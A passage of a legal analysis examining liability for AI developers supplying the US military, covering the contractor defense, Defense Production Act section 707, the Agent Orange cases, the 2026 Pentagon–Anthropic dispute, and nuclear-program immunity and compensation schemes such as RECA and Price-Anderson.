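The classified agreements that the Pentagon announced in May 2026 make such disputes more likely. Suppose a developer's model runs on a secret network at an overseas base and flags visitors for guards to search. Commanders know its error rates and, to keep visitors moving through the gate, choose a setting that flags fewer people but misses more attackers. An attacker gets through and injures a soldier, whose losses total $1 million.

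Under *Saleh*, the developer would have had a good chance of ending the soldier's suit even if it had made mistakes, because its system was part of a combat operation under military command. After *Hencely*, the result depends on what the soldier blames. If the soldier claims that the setting let too many attackers through, that challenges a military decision, and the developer should win. The soldier could not recover damages from the United States either.

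The developer would be in Fluor's position if its contract gave it two days to install updates and it took two weeks to install the one that would have caught the attacker. It would probably also be liable for an error the contract did not mention. Suppose the model worked badly in dust storms and the developer had never tested it in one. The Army asked for a system that could screen visitors, and nothing stopped the developer from testing it properly.

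The Army and the developer will often share the blame for an accident like this one. In a state that follows the rule Alito described, a developer responsible for a tenth of the harm might have to pay for all of it. It would then have the same reason as Fluor to blame the commanders and demand their records.

CACI's formal place in the chain of command did not settle who had been in charge at Abu Ghraib. A computer log showing which officer chose the setting, and when, would be much better evidence, but many of those records would be classified, and the government might refuse to release them. The developer could then lose a valid defense for lack of proof if the judge excluded the log, or win without proving its defense if the judge dismissed the suit.

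That possibility weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose the late update was the developer's fault and the soldier would certainly win at trial. If there is a 60% chance that the government will claim the privilege and the court will dismiss the case, the developer's expected cost falls from $1 million to $400,000. Unlike *Boyle* and *Yearsley*, a dismissal for secrecy doesn't require the government to have made any decision about the conduct in dispute, so it can protect a developer from the consequences of a mistake that no official knew about.

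A developer cannot rely on this protection, because the government decides for its own reasons whether to claim the privilege. The privilege also does not make the developer's commercial records secret merely because the Army uses the same model. Training records, safety tests and complaints from other customers may all be stored outside the classified network. If the public version of the model also fails in dust storms, the soldier may be able to prove much of the case without requesting secret documents.

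## Compelled production: Agent Orange and the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Contractors usually choose to work for the government, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order a company to do so. Section 707 protects anyone who obeys from having to pay damages. If that protection covers injuries to third parties, an order could shield an AI developer more than *Yearsley* or *Boyle* does. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with such an order in February 2026 but did not issue one, so the best evidence of how compulsion affects liability comes from the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military sprayed in Vietnam.

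### What the government can order

The government most often uses the Act to get its orders filled first. An agency attaches a rating to a contract, and the company must fill that "rated order" before its other work. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

The president can also force a company to accept a contract if he finds it capable of doing the work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government used these broader powers to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have seldom had to define the limits of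 these powers. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without serious disruption.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply what the buyer wants, unless the department directs otherwise. A company that willfully disobeys a valid order commits a crime, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year.

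### Two readings of section 707

The protection comes from a single sentence in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under it, "no person shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for acts or omissions "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

On the narrow reading, the sentence protects a company from customers whose orders it had to delay. If an Army order takes up a developer's computing capacity for a month, and the developer breaks its contract with a hospital that had reserved the same capacity, Section 707 stops the hospital from collecting damages. Haynes Boone describes the clause this way. The need for such protection arose in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), where the Fifth Circuit held that an aircraft maker could rely on the government's Vietnam War priorities,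 including informal ones, to excuse late deliveries.

On the broad reading, the sentence also blocks tort claims by people who never dealt with the company. The text supports this reading, because "damages" is the ordinary word for what an injured person wins and nothing in the sentence limits it to breach of contract. In 1952 Congress widened the clause slightly by deleting "his" from "his compliance", apparently so that a company could also rely on an order that someone else, such as its supplier, had obeyed.

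The rest of the section supports the narrow reading. Its second sentence forbids companies to discriminate against rated orders, and its heading refers to invalid regulations and to orders affected by priorities, not to injuries. The broad reading is also hard to square with *Boyle*. Military suppliers routinely work under rated orders, so if every such order blocked tort claims, the Supreme Court would have had little need to create a contractor defense.

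But the second sentence also gives companies a fairness argument, because it bars them from charging the government more for a rated order than for "generally comparable" work. Suppose a developer charges commercial customers $10 million for a service, and the Army's use of it would add $4 million in expected liability. An ordinary contractor could ask for $14 million, and the Justice Department argued in *GEO Group* that contractors can include the risk of lawsuits in their prices. A developer under a rated order can raise its price only if it shows that the Army's work is not comparable to its other sales. Otherwise, it must bear the extra risk itself.

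Courts had not settled how far section 707 applies to tort claims by 2020, when the pandemic revived interest in the Act, and no later ruling appears to have done so. In the closest cases, families sued Tyson Foods after meatpacking workers died of COVID-19. Tyson cited an April 2020 executive order under the Act on keeping meat plants open. Two federal appeals courts, in 2021 and 2022, sent the suits back to state court without deciding what section 707 covers. The president had delegated powers to the agriculture secretary and had not ordered Tyson to do anything. An AI developer would likewise need an order addressed to it, not just a presidential statement that AI is vital to national defense.

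Even if section 707 covers torts, the injury still has to result from compliance. In a 2014 case about a drug overdose, the Supreme Court read "results from" to mean that the harm would not have happened without the alleged cause. That test is easy to meet. If the Army orders trucks and the maker's delivery driver hits a pedestrian while texting, the injury meets the test because the truck would not have been on the road without the order. A court that read "indirectly" literally might protect the maker. A court that followed the reasoning of *Hencely* would ask whether the order required the careless act, which it did not.

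### The makers of Agent Orange

Between 1964 and 1968, the military bought Agent Orange from several chemical companies under fixed-price contracts that it imposed through the Defense Production Act. It prescribed the formula and told the companies to mark the drums with an orange band and no other indication of their use. The herbicide contained dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of manufacturing one of its ingredients. Veterans later blamed it for cancers and other illnesses and for birth defects in their children.

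Seven manufacturers settled the veterans' class action for $180 million in May 1984, just before trial. The fund earned interest and paid about $197 million to some 52,000 veterans and survivors, an average of roughly $3,800 each.

Two of the companies then asked the United States to reimburse them. Hercules had contributed about $18.8 million to the settlement and Thompson about $3.1 million. They argued that the government had forced them to make the herbicide, had dictated the formula and had known more about its dangers than they did, so it must have implicitly promised to cover the consequences. A federal appeals court refused, partly because they had settled voluntarily when the contractor defense would have protected them. That reasoning was harsh, because the Supreme Court did not decide *Boyle* until four years after the settlement.

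The Supreme Court also ruled against the companies, in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), but on other grounds. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for six justices, found that the government had made no implied promise to reimburse them. By supplying the formula, it had vouched that the companies could make the herbicide from it, but that assurance did not cover lawsuits over the herbicide's use. Officials also normally lacked the power to make an open-ended promise to pay. The fact that the government had compelled production might help show what the two sides had agreed to, but it did not create an agreement.

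The companies cited section 707 as evidence that the government had meant to protect them. Rehnquist replied that the section provides immunity, not indemnity, so it may defeat a claim against a company but does not require the government to pay if that defense fails. The Justice Department had gone further and urged the Court to adopt the narrow reading, under which section 707 protects companies only from claims by customers whose orders were displaced. The Court said it did not need to decide whether that reading was correct.

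Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, would have let the companies try to prove their case. He thought it plausible that the government had agreed to bear unusual risks, since it compelled production under threat of criminal penalties and controlled the product and the knowledge about it. His view is more attractive for compelled work than for ordinary contracts, because a company that cannot refuse has little chance to bargain for protection. But because his opinion was a dissent, a developer that wants the government to pay needs an express indemnity contract, which a separate law allows for some defense work.

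Suits over Agent Orange continued because many veterans became ill after the settlement fund had run out. In 2001 the Second Circuit held that the settlement did not bind two such veterans, since nobody had properly represented their interests in 1984. In 2003 the Supreme Court split evenly over one veteran's case, which left the ruling in place for him. The manufacturers therefore had to defend the design in court, and this time they could use *Boyle*.

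The companies won in the Second Circuit in 2008. The veterans argued that the military had specified the herbicide but not the dioxin, and that the companies could have made a cleaner version. The court answered that the military had studied the product and kept ordering it, and that an informed decision to reorder counted as approval even though the specifications did not mention the contaminant. The court also found no evidence that the companies had hidden a danger serious enough to affect the military's decision. In a companion case, it rejected similar tort claims by Vietnamese citizens.

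These rulings rested on the contractor defense, so they did not settle what section 707 covers. Compulsion alone was also not enough. The companies still had to satisfy *Boyle*'s three-part test, which they did by proving what officials had known. 3M's similar argument about its firefighting foam failed before trial because of evidence that it had withheld studies. A developer that obeys an order to supply a model should therefore record what it told the government, in case section 707 turns out to protect it only from claims by its own customers.

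### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the contract terms for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which American defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The terms allowed the agencies to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

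The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records both sides' reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the limits reflected how the models behave and where they fail, not doubts about the military's expertise, and he offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

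Pentagon officials objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested the military could call it in real time to ask for an exception. He also worried that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since they treated the company as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

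Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon chose the designation. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the changeover. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on March 4. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

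Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in late March while the case continued. The administration appealed (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). On August 27, Lin granted a permanent injunction, ruling that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had misused a statute aimed at sabotage. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier and end its contracts lawfully.

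On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result under the other statute, voting two to one to let the Pentagon continue removing Claude and barring it from defense work. Judge Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorized military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

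Neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act would have allowed Hegseth to carry out his other threat. Some of Lin's findings would still matter in a tort suit. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users type. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. If a soldier used Claude recklessly, Anthropic could show that it had no way to know or intervene. If Claude itself had a dangerous flaw, that evidence would help Anthropic much less, unless the tests had revealed the flaw and officials had accepted it.

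Section 707 would also have been a weak defense if Anthropic had given in to the threat and someone had been injured as a result. The section covers compliance with an order issued under the Act, not a contract signed to avoid one. Anthropic could cite the Fifth Circuit's willingness to count informal priorities in the dispute over late airliners. But that case concerned a buyer's contract claim, and a court might hesitate to deny a stranger the right to sue because of a private conversation between the company and an official.

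### An order for priority access

If the Pentagon only ordered a developer to serve it before other customers, the military would get the same model as everyone else. Rozenshtein considers such orders the best-established use of the Act, and the government already uses them for software and information technology.

Section 707 clearly protects the developer from those customers. If the order slows a hospital's message-sorting tool and costs the hospital $2 million, the hospital cannot recover that money from the developer. A patient hurt because an urgent message was delayed has no contract with the developer and would have to sue in tort. That claim fails on the broad reading of section 707, because the delay resulted from compliance with the order. On the narrow reading, the patient can sue but must still prove carelessness, which is hard when the developer was obeying a lawful order. The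 patient has a better case if the developer knew about the slowdown a day ahead and didn't tell the hospital, because the order did not require silence.

The developer's protection should be weaker when the government's own use of the model causes harm. Suppose the model misreads a map and sends an Army truck into a car. The car's driver can argue that the order gave the Army priority but didn't affect how the model read maps. The developer can reply that the Army would not have had the model that day without the order. The developer might win on a literal test of causation, but the same argument would protect it from liability for almost any flaw in its commercial product just because the Army needed it quickly. Scalia rejected a similar result in *Boyle* when he said that a person injured by a stock helicopter could sue its maker.

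### An order to remove usage limits

The demand on Anthropic in February 2026 was closer to an order for the same model on different terms. Whether the Act allows that depends on whether Claude's usage limits are part of the product. The government would argue that Claude is the same model with or without them, and that the government can allocate services on whatever conditions it considers necessary. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of what it sells, and that nobody can buy Claude without them. It could also cite the rule that lets companies reject a buyer who will not meet their regular terms, though the Commerce Department can override that rule.

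Rozenshtein finds the question close but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual, with no technical enforcement. That finding also helps the government, because removing the limits would not require Anthropic to change the model.

If the military then used Claude in an autonomous weapon and the weapon hit a family's house, the developer would have its best case under section 707, because it had refused that use, the government had compelled it, and the injury followed. The developer would not have to rely entirely on the broad reading. The government directed the use after Amodei had explained why he thought Claude unsuitable, so the developer could also argue that the family was challenging a military decision. A suit against the United States would probably face the discretionary-function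 or combatant-activities exception, so the family could well recover nothing from the developer or the government.

Section 707 would matter most if a court later held that the order was unlawful. *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if the government validly authorized its work, but section 707 expressly covers compliance with an order that turns out to be invalid. Rozenshtein thinks a developer would probably obey under protest and ask a court for emergency relief, because disobedience is a crime. If the weapon injured someone before the court held the order invalid, the developer could still have a complete defense, provided that section 707 covers torts.

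Other flaws would remain the developer's responsibility on any sensible reading. If Claude exposed employees' medical records while doing ordinary payroll work for the Pentagon, the breach would have happened even with the limits in place, because the old terms already allowed payroll work. It would be unfair for the employees to lose their claim just because the same order also lifted the limit on autonomous weapons.

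The broad reading would also reward a developer for holding out. A company that agrees to "any lawful use" is performing a contract it accepted, and a priority rating on that contract would compel only the timing of its performance. A company that refuses until the government orders it to remove its limits can say that everything the military does beyond them results from compliance. If those extra uses injure people, the willing company has to defend itself under *Boyle*, while the one that waited for an order may owe nothing. A developer could ask a friendly official to compel it. Courts would have reason to resist a reading that rewarded such an arrangement, especially since the government argued against that reading in *Hercules*.

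### An order to retrain the model

The Pentagon could go further and order a developer to train its safeguards out of the model. The government's legal position would be weakest here, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Lin found that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model the way companies update ordinary software and must train a replacement. Agencies have claimed that the Act lets them order products a company does not normally make, but Rozenshtein notes that the text does not clearly authorize this, and courts have recently been skeptical of sweeping claims of power based on unclear statutes.

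The Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, so the government could reply that retraining qualifies. It could also present the new version as another variant of the dedicated models Anthropic already makes for national-security customers. A court might be more receptive if the order required a small adjustment of a kind the company had already sold.

Forcing a developer to change how its model responds might also violate the First Amendment if choosing those responses is a form of expression, which the Supreme Court has not settled. Lin's ruling does not answer this question, because she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, not that it had dictated Claude's output. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order this,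 but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer statute than the Defense Production Act.

The order would directly cause some injuries. If the government demands a model that never refuses a targeting request, and the model helps target the wrong building, the missing refusal is what the government ordered. On the broad reading, section 707 would protect the developer. On the narrow reading, the developer would probably still have a defense under *Boyle* if it had disclosed the risks it knew about.

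Side effects are harder to judge. Training a model to stop refusing one kind of request can change its behavior elsewhere. Suppose the retrained model also begins to recommend unsafe drug doses at a military hospital. Nobody ordered that, but it would not have happened without the order, so the word "indirectly" fits well. The answer should depend on what the developer could have done about it. If the order allowed a month, and the developer's usual two-week tests would have caught the problem, skipping them was its own choice. If the order required delivery in three days, the lack of testing also resulted from compliance.

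An order with such a short deadline could leave patients worse off than an ordinary rushed purchase would. Haste normally weakens a developer's *Boyle* defense, but under the broad reading of section 707, haste imposed by the government would help the developer because it would explain the missing tests.

Section 707 should not protect a developer that released the retrained model to the public, because the order would require a version for the military and the company itself would choose to sell it to everyone else.

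### Expiring powers and a permanent protection

Most of the Act's powers are temporary, and Congress has let them lapse before. They expired on September 30, 2025, and a stopgap spending law extended the Act that November (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A new stopgap law (Congressional Record, 2026), signed on September 2, postponed the next expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed it 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension was one short provision in a large spending bill, so those margins are weak evidence of support for using the Act on AI companies.

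Congress exempted section 707 from the sunset, so a company that obeyed a valid order in November could still rely on that section in a lawsuit years later. Companies must also keep performing the rated contracts they already have. If the other powers lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though Haynes Boone considers it arguable that they could still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carry a rating. A developer might therefore still receive a compulsory order after the lapse, but only if it already held such a contract. Without an order to comply with, it would have nothing for section 707 to protect.

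A bill before Congress, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the powers for longer, until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, 2026, but as of August the Senate had no companion bill. The bill would also limit when the president can use Title I of the DPA, which contains the priority and allocation powers. At present he needs only to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he could use these powers only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he had declared, or a public health emergency.

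Under that bill, Hegseth could not have relied on a contract dispute alone. The president would have had to declare an emergency, or tie the demand to one he had already declared. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly often, so this requirement might delay an order to an AI developer more than prevent it. June 2026 amendment text on the House Rules Committee (2026) website would limit controls on a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. That limit would matter if the government tried to ration computer chips among AI companies, but probably not if it ordered one company to supply one model.

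The bill's changes to Title I, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, do not address liability. Congress could settle the question *Hercules* left open by adding a few words to section 707, either limiting it to claims by displaced customers or expressly extending it to injuries. If Congress chose to cover injuries, it would also have to decide whether the government should compensate the victims, which section 707 does not require.

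## Nuclear weapons contractors: immunity, indemnity and compensation

The American nuclear weapons program is the closest historical case of private organizations building a dangerous technology for the government in a race with a rival. Congress protected the program's contractors in two ways. It ended their liability for weapons tests, which left most victims with nobody to sue. It let people sue contractors over the plants that made the weapons, but had the government pay.

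### The testing program

When the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the weapons program after the Second World War, contractors, including the University of California, employed about 38,000 of the 44,000 people working on it. After the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949 and the Korean War began, the government gave nuclear weapons its highest priority. Between 1951 and 1962 it set off more than 100 bombs in the open air in Nevada. Soldiers and civilian workers took part in the tests, and the fallout drifted over towns downwind.

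Officials controlled the tests closely. The commission, the National Security Council and the president had to approve a detailed plan for each one, according to Judge Anderson's opinion in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987). Participants who later fell ill sued the contractors instead of the government, because the contractors did not share its immunity. The government had also agreed to indemnify most of the contractors for any tort liability and their legal costs. A participant who won against one of these contractors would therefore collect from the taxpayer without overcoming the exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act.

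The contractors had little money at stake, but they told Congress that the suits damaged their reputations and took staff away from research. The Justice Department supported them, arguing that they were not "typical contract suppliers of commercially provided goods or services" but instruments of national policy, doing a job that only a government does. In October 1984 Congress made the United States the sole defendant in these suits. Justice Thomas mentioned this law in *Hencely* as an example of the protection Congress can choose to give.

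### How two rules removed the claim

Suppose a civilian worker at a test got cancer after standing where the safety plan allowed, and lost $1 million. After 1984 the worker's claim would go through four steps:

1. Suit: the worker sues the contractor for negligence under state law.
2. Certification: the attorney general certifies that the suit concerns a contractor's work on the testing program. If the worker sued in state court, the case moves to federal court.
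3. Substitution: the United States replaces the contractor, and the FTCA replaces the worker's state-law claim against the company.
4. Exception: the government argues that the safety plan was a policy choice. If the judge agrees, the discretionary-function exception ends the case.

The worker can't sue the contractor instead, because the 1984 law allows a claim only against the United States. Before the law, the same worker could have won $1 million from the contractor, and the government would have reimbursed the contractor. Now the worker recovers nothing, because the law substitutes the United States as the defendant and the discretionary-function exception protects it from the claim. Either rule alone would have left the worker with a defendant who could be held liable.

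The participants in *Consolidated Atmospheric Testing* lost this way. Because the law applied to suits they had already filed, they argued that Congress had unconstitutionally taken their claims. Anderson answered that nobody has a vested right to a tort claim before a final judgment, so Congress needed only a rational reason to change it. He accepted sparing the contractors public embarrassment as such a reason. Judge Bownes of the First Circuit had rejected a similar challenge in *Hammond v. United States* the year before. A similar law for AI developers would probably survive this kind of challenge too, even if Congress passed it after an accident.

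Anderson then held that the discretionary-function exception covered the safety decisions. The plans set limits on radiation exposure but let the officer in charge exceed them when a test required it. Weighing safety against the aims of a test was a policy judgment, even when a scientist made it on the spot.

People who lived downwind had sued the United States directly. In *Allen v. United States* (1987), nearly 1,200 plaintiffs alleged about 500 deaths and injuries. The trial judge heard 24 sample claims over 13 weeks and found the government liable on nine, mainly because officials had monitored the fallout poorly and told the public too little. The Tenth Circuit reversed all nine. Judge Logan accepted that the government could probably have planned better, but no one had shown that staff at the test site disobeyed a specific instruction.

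Judge McKay agreed reluctantly. He listed failures that ordinary tort law would have punished, including a decision not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". He thought it unfair that a few cancer victims should bear the burden of a program that benefited everyone, but he concluded that only Congress could help them. In 1988, the Supreme Court declined to review either case, as *Roberts v. United States* (D. Nev. 1989) notes.

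These rulings did not give the government complete immunity for nuclear testing. In *Prescott v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let 220 workers from the Nevada site continue their suit. Judge Norris held that the government had to prove that each alleged mistake, such as failing to provide protective clothing, came from a policy choice, and it had offered no evidence of this. An earlier suit had survived an appeal because the plaintiffs alleged that officials never developed safety procedures that their own rules required.

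The 1984 law has moved several times in the statute books. Congress moved it from Title 50 to Title 10 in December 2025, according to the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Testing Liability Act* (2025). It still covers only injuries from radiation in an atomic weapons testing program, so a contractor that ran an AI model at a nuclear laboratory could not invoke it after an ordinary software accident.

### Payments from Congress

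In 1990, nearly 40 years after the first Nevada tests, Congress gave victims of nuclear testing a substitute for lawsuits. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) pays fixed sums to people who were in a listed place for a set time and later developed a listed disease. They do not have to prove that radiation caused the disease. The program also covers uranium workers.

RECA stopped accepting new claims in June 2024 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress revived it on July 4, 2025, in a budget law, and extended it to people who had lived near waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) and the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* page give the old and new compensation amounts.

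| Who can claim | Before the lapse | Since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who lived downwind of the tests | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| People present at a test | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| People who lived near Manhattan Project waste | Nothing | $50,000, or their unreimbursed medical costs if higher; $25,000 to survivors |

Before the revival, the government had approved 42,596 claims worth $2.74 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Awards to Date* (2026). The average award was about $64,000. On November 17, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that awards under the revived program had passed $1 billion. By then people had filed more than 67,000 new claims and the department had approved more than 14,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026).

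RECA is better than a lawsuit for someone with a weak case. Cancer has many causes, so it is hard to prove that radiation caused a particular case, and in *Allen* the government won 14 of the 24 sample claims at trial. A person who could have proved a $1 million loss does worse under RECA, since $100,000 covers only a tenth of it. The contractors pay nothing either way, so the program gives them no reason to be careful.

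The program is also temporary, with claims due by December 31, 2027. Stone (2025) argues that such deadlines leave survivors repeatedly unsure whether Congress will renew the program. A House bill would extend it for 15 years, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026).

In 2000, Congress passed a law to compensate sick employees of the weapons plants. Under the U.S. Code's *Exclusivity of remedy against the United States and against contractors and subcontractors*, this compensation replaces any liability of the United States or its contractors. These workers gave up their tort claims under the same law that compensated them, whereas people injured by the tests waited six years after the 1984 law for RECA.

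### Price-Anderson: keeping the claim and guaranteeing the money

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 takes the opposite approach by letting victims keep their claims and arranging in advance who will pay. Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and neither the plants' owners nor their suppliers would risk bankruptcy.

A reactor owner's coverage also pays for its suppliers' liability. If a faulty valve releases radiation, the victims don't have to work out which company has enough money to compensate them. Lawyers call this "channeling" liability. After a severe release, the owner must also waive most of its legal defenses.

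The money comes in two layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures for large reactors:

- Insurance: each plant site carries $500 million of private liability cover, the most that insurers will sell.
- Industry pool: if the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 large reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a 5% surcharge.

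With the surcharge, the pool comes to about $15.8 billion and the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year into the pool, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full amount.

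No American accident has used the pool. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost about $71 million. That record is little evidence that $16.3 billion would be enough for the kind of accident the cap was meant for. The Congressional Research Service puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, at more than $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident at an American plant would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half as much.

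Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. Suppose a company has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Its expected liability would be $10 million a year without a cap and $1.6 million with a $16 billion cap. With the cap, it would have no financial reason to spend $5 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk. But the cap changes little for a company with only $16 billion in assets, which could not pay more than that anyway, and compulsory insurance makes its victims more likely to get the first $16 billion.

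Companies that run nuclear facilities for the Energy Department have a more generous arrangement. The department indemnifies them for their full liability, which is capped at $16.6 billion per accident in the United States, so taxpayers pay from the first dollar. Since damages give these contractors no reason to be careful, Congress let the department fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees can be prosecuted for willful violations. The government can offer Price-Anderson coverage to new reactors and contractors until the end of 2065.

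### Hanford and Rocky Flats

The Hanford plant in Washington State made plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. DuPont ran it during the war for its costs plus a fee of $1, and General Electric took over in 1946. The plant released radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. The public did not learn how much until 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of old records. More than 2,000 people sued the companies.

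In 2008 the Ninth Circuit refused to allow DuPont and General Electric the government contractor defense, even though they had a sympathetic case for it, having worked on a secret weapon in wartime at the government's request. Congress had passed Price-Anderson three decades before *Boyle*, and the court held that the act's detailed system of liability and indemnity ruled out a defense created by judges. The court also held the companies strictly liable and rejected their argument that they should be exempt because they had been performing a public duty.

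The ruling fits the reasoning in *Boyle* better than it may seem. Scalia wanted to stop juries from imposing costs that contractors would pass on to the government, but in Price-Anderson, Congress had already agreed that the government would bear those costs.

Even after the companies lost the defense, plaintiffs had to prove that Hanford's iodine had probably caused their illness. Of the first six whose claims went to trial, four could not persuade a jury of this, and two won a little over $500,000 in total. Price-Anderson guaranteed plaintiffs a solvent defendant, but the last claims did not settle until 2015, about 25 years after the litigation began.

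Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical ran the plant until 1975, then Rockwell until 1989. When owners of contaminated land nearby sued, the Tenth Circuit held that the government and the two contractors could be liable under state tort law, according to ELR's *McKay v. United States* (1983). In 1990 other landowners brought a class action against the two companies. A jury found for the landowners in 2006, and with interest and punitive damages the judgment came to about $926 million.

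The Tenth Circuit threw out that judgment in 2010 because the trial court had not required the jury to find physical damage or loss of use of the kind that counts as a "nuclear incident" under Price-Anderson. A fall in property values was not enough. In 2015 the same court, in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, held that the landowners could still rely on an ordinary state-law nuisance claim. Dow and Rockwell settled for $375 million in 2016, and the Energy Department covered the cost under its indemnities.

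Landowners near Rocky Flats and people who lived near the Nevada tests sued over radiation from the same weapons program. The landowners shared $375 million, while the Nevada plaintiffs, in *Allen*, got nothing from the courts. The landowners did better largely because the law let them sue contractors that the government had indemnified.

### Indemnity for unusually hazardous work

A defense contractor can sometimes get an indemnity like Dow's without a new act of Congress. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies with national-defense functions to make contracts on special terms when that would help the national defense. Under an executive order from the same year, as later amended, those terms can include a promise to pay for losses from risks that are "unusually hazardous or nuclear in nature". Agencies can promise more than Congress has appropriated, which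 officials normally cannot do. The Navy has used this power for the builders of its nuclear-powered ships.

The contractor must request the indemnity, the head of the agency must normally approve it, and the contract must define the hazardous risk. The standard clause covers injuries to outsiders that the contractor's insurance does not pay for, including those caused by ordinary carelessness. It excludes losses caused by the willful misconduct or bad faith of the contractor's senior managers.

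The makers of Agent Orange had no such clause. In *Hercules*, the Supreme Court cited this law as a reason not to find an implied promise, since its formal procedure would be unnecessary if contractors could get the same protection without it.

An AI developer could plausibly ask for this indemnity for a model that helps control weapons or runs offensive cyber operations. The case would be weak for a payroll assistant, whose mistakes are neither unusual nor especially hazardous. The contract's definition of the covered risk also needs care. If it covers "loss of control of an autonomous weapon" and the model leaks the home addresses of soldiers' families, the developer is not indemnified for the leak.

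An indemnified contractor can still raise *Yearsley* or *Boyle* as a defense. If an indemnified AI developer wins under *Boyle*, the victim recovers nothing and the government has nothing to reimburse. An official who wants victims to be paid could ask the developer to waive the defense in return for the indemnity, much as reactor owners waive defenses for severe releases.

### Proposals for a nuclear-style system for AI

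*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a federal body certify AI developers' safety practices, following the example of Price-Anderson. A cap on liability would encourage developers to document their risks thoroughly. The paper also proposes holding developers responsible for misuse by others, as nuclear operators can be liable when poor security lets a third party cause harm.

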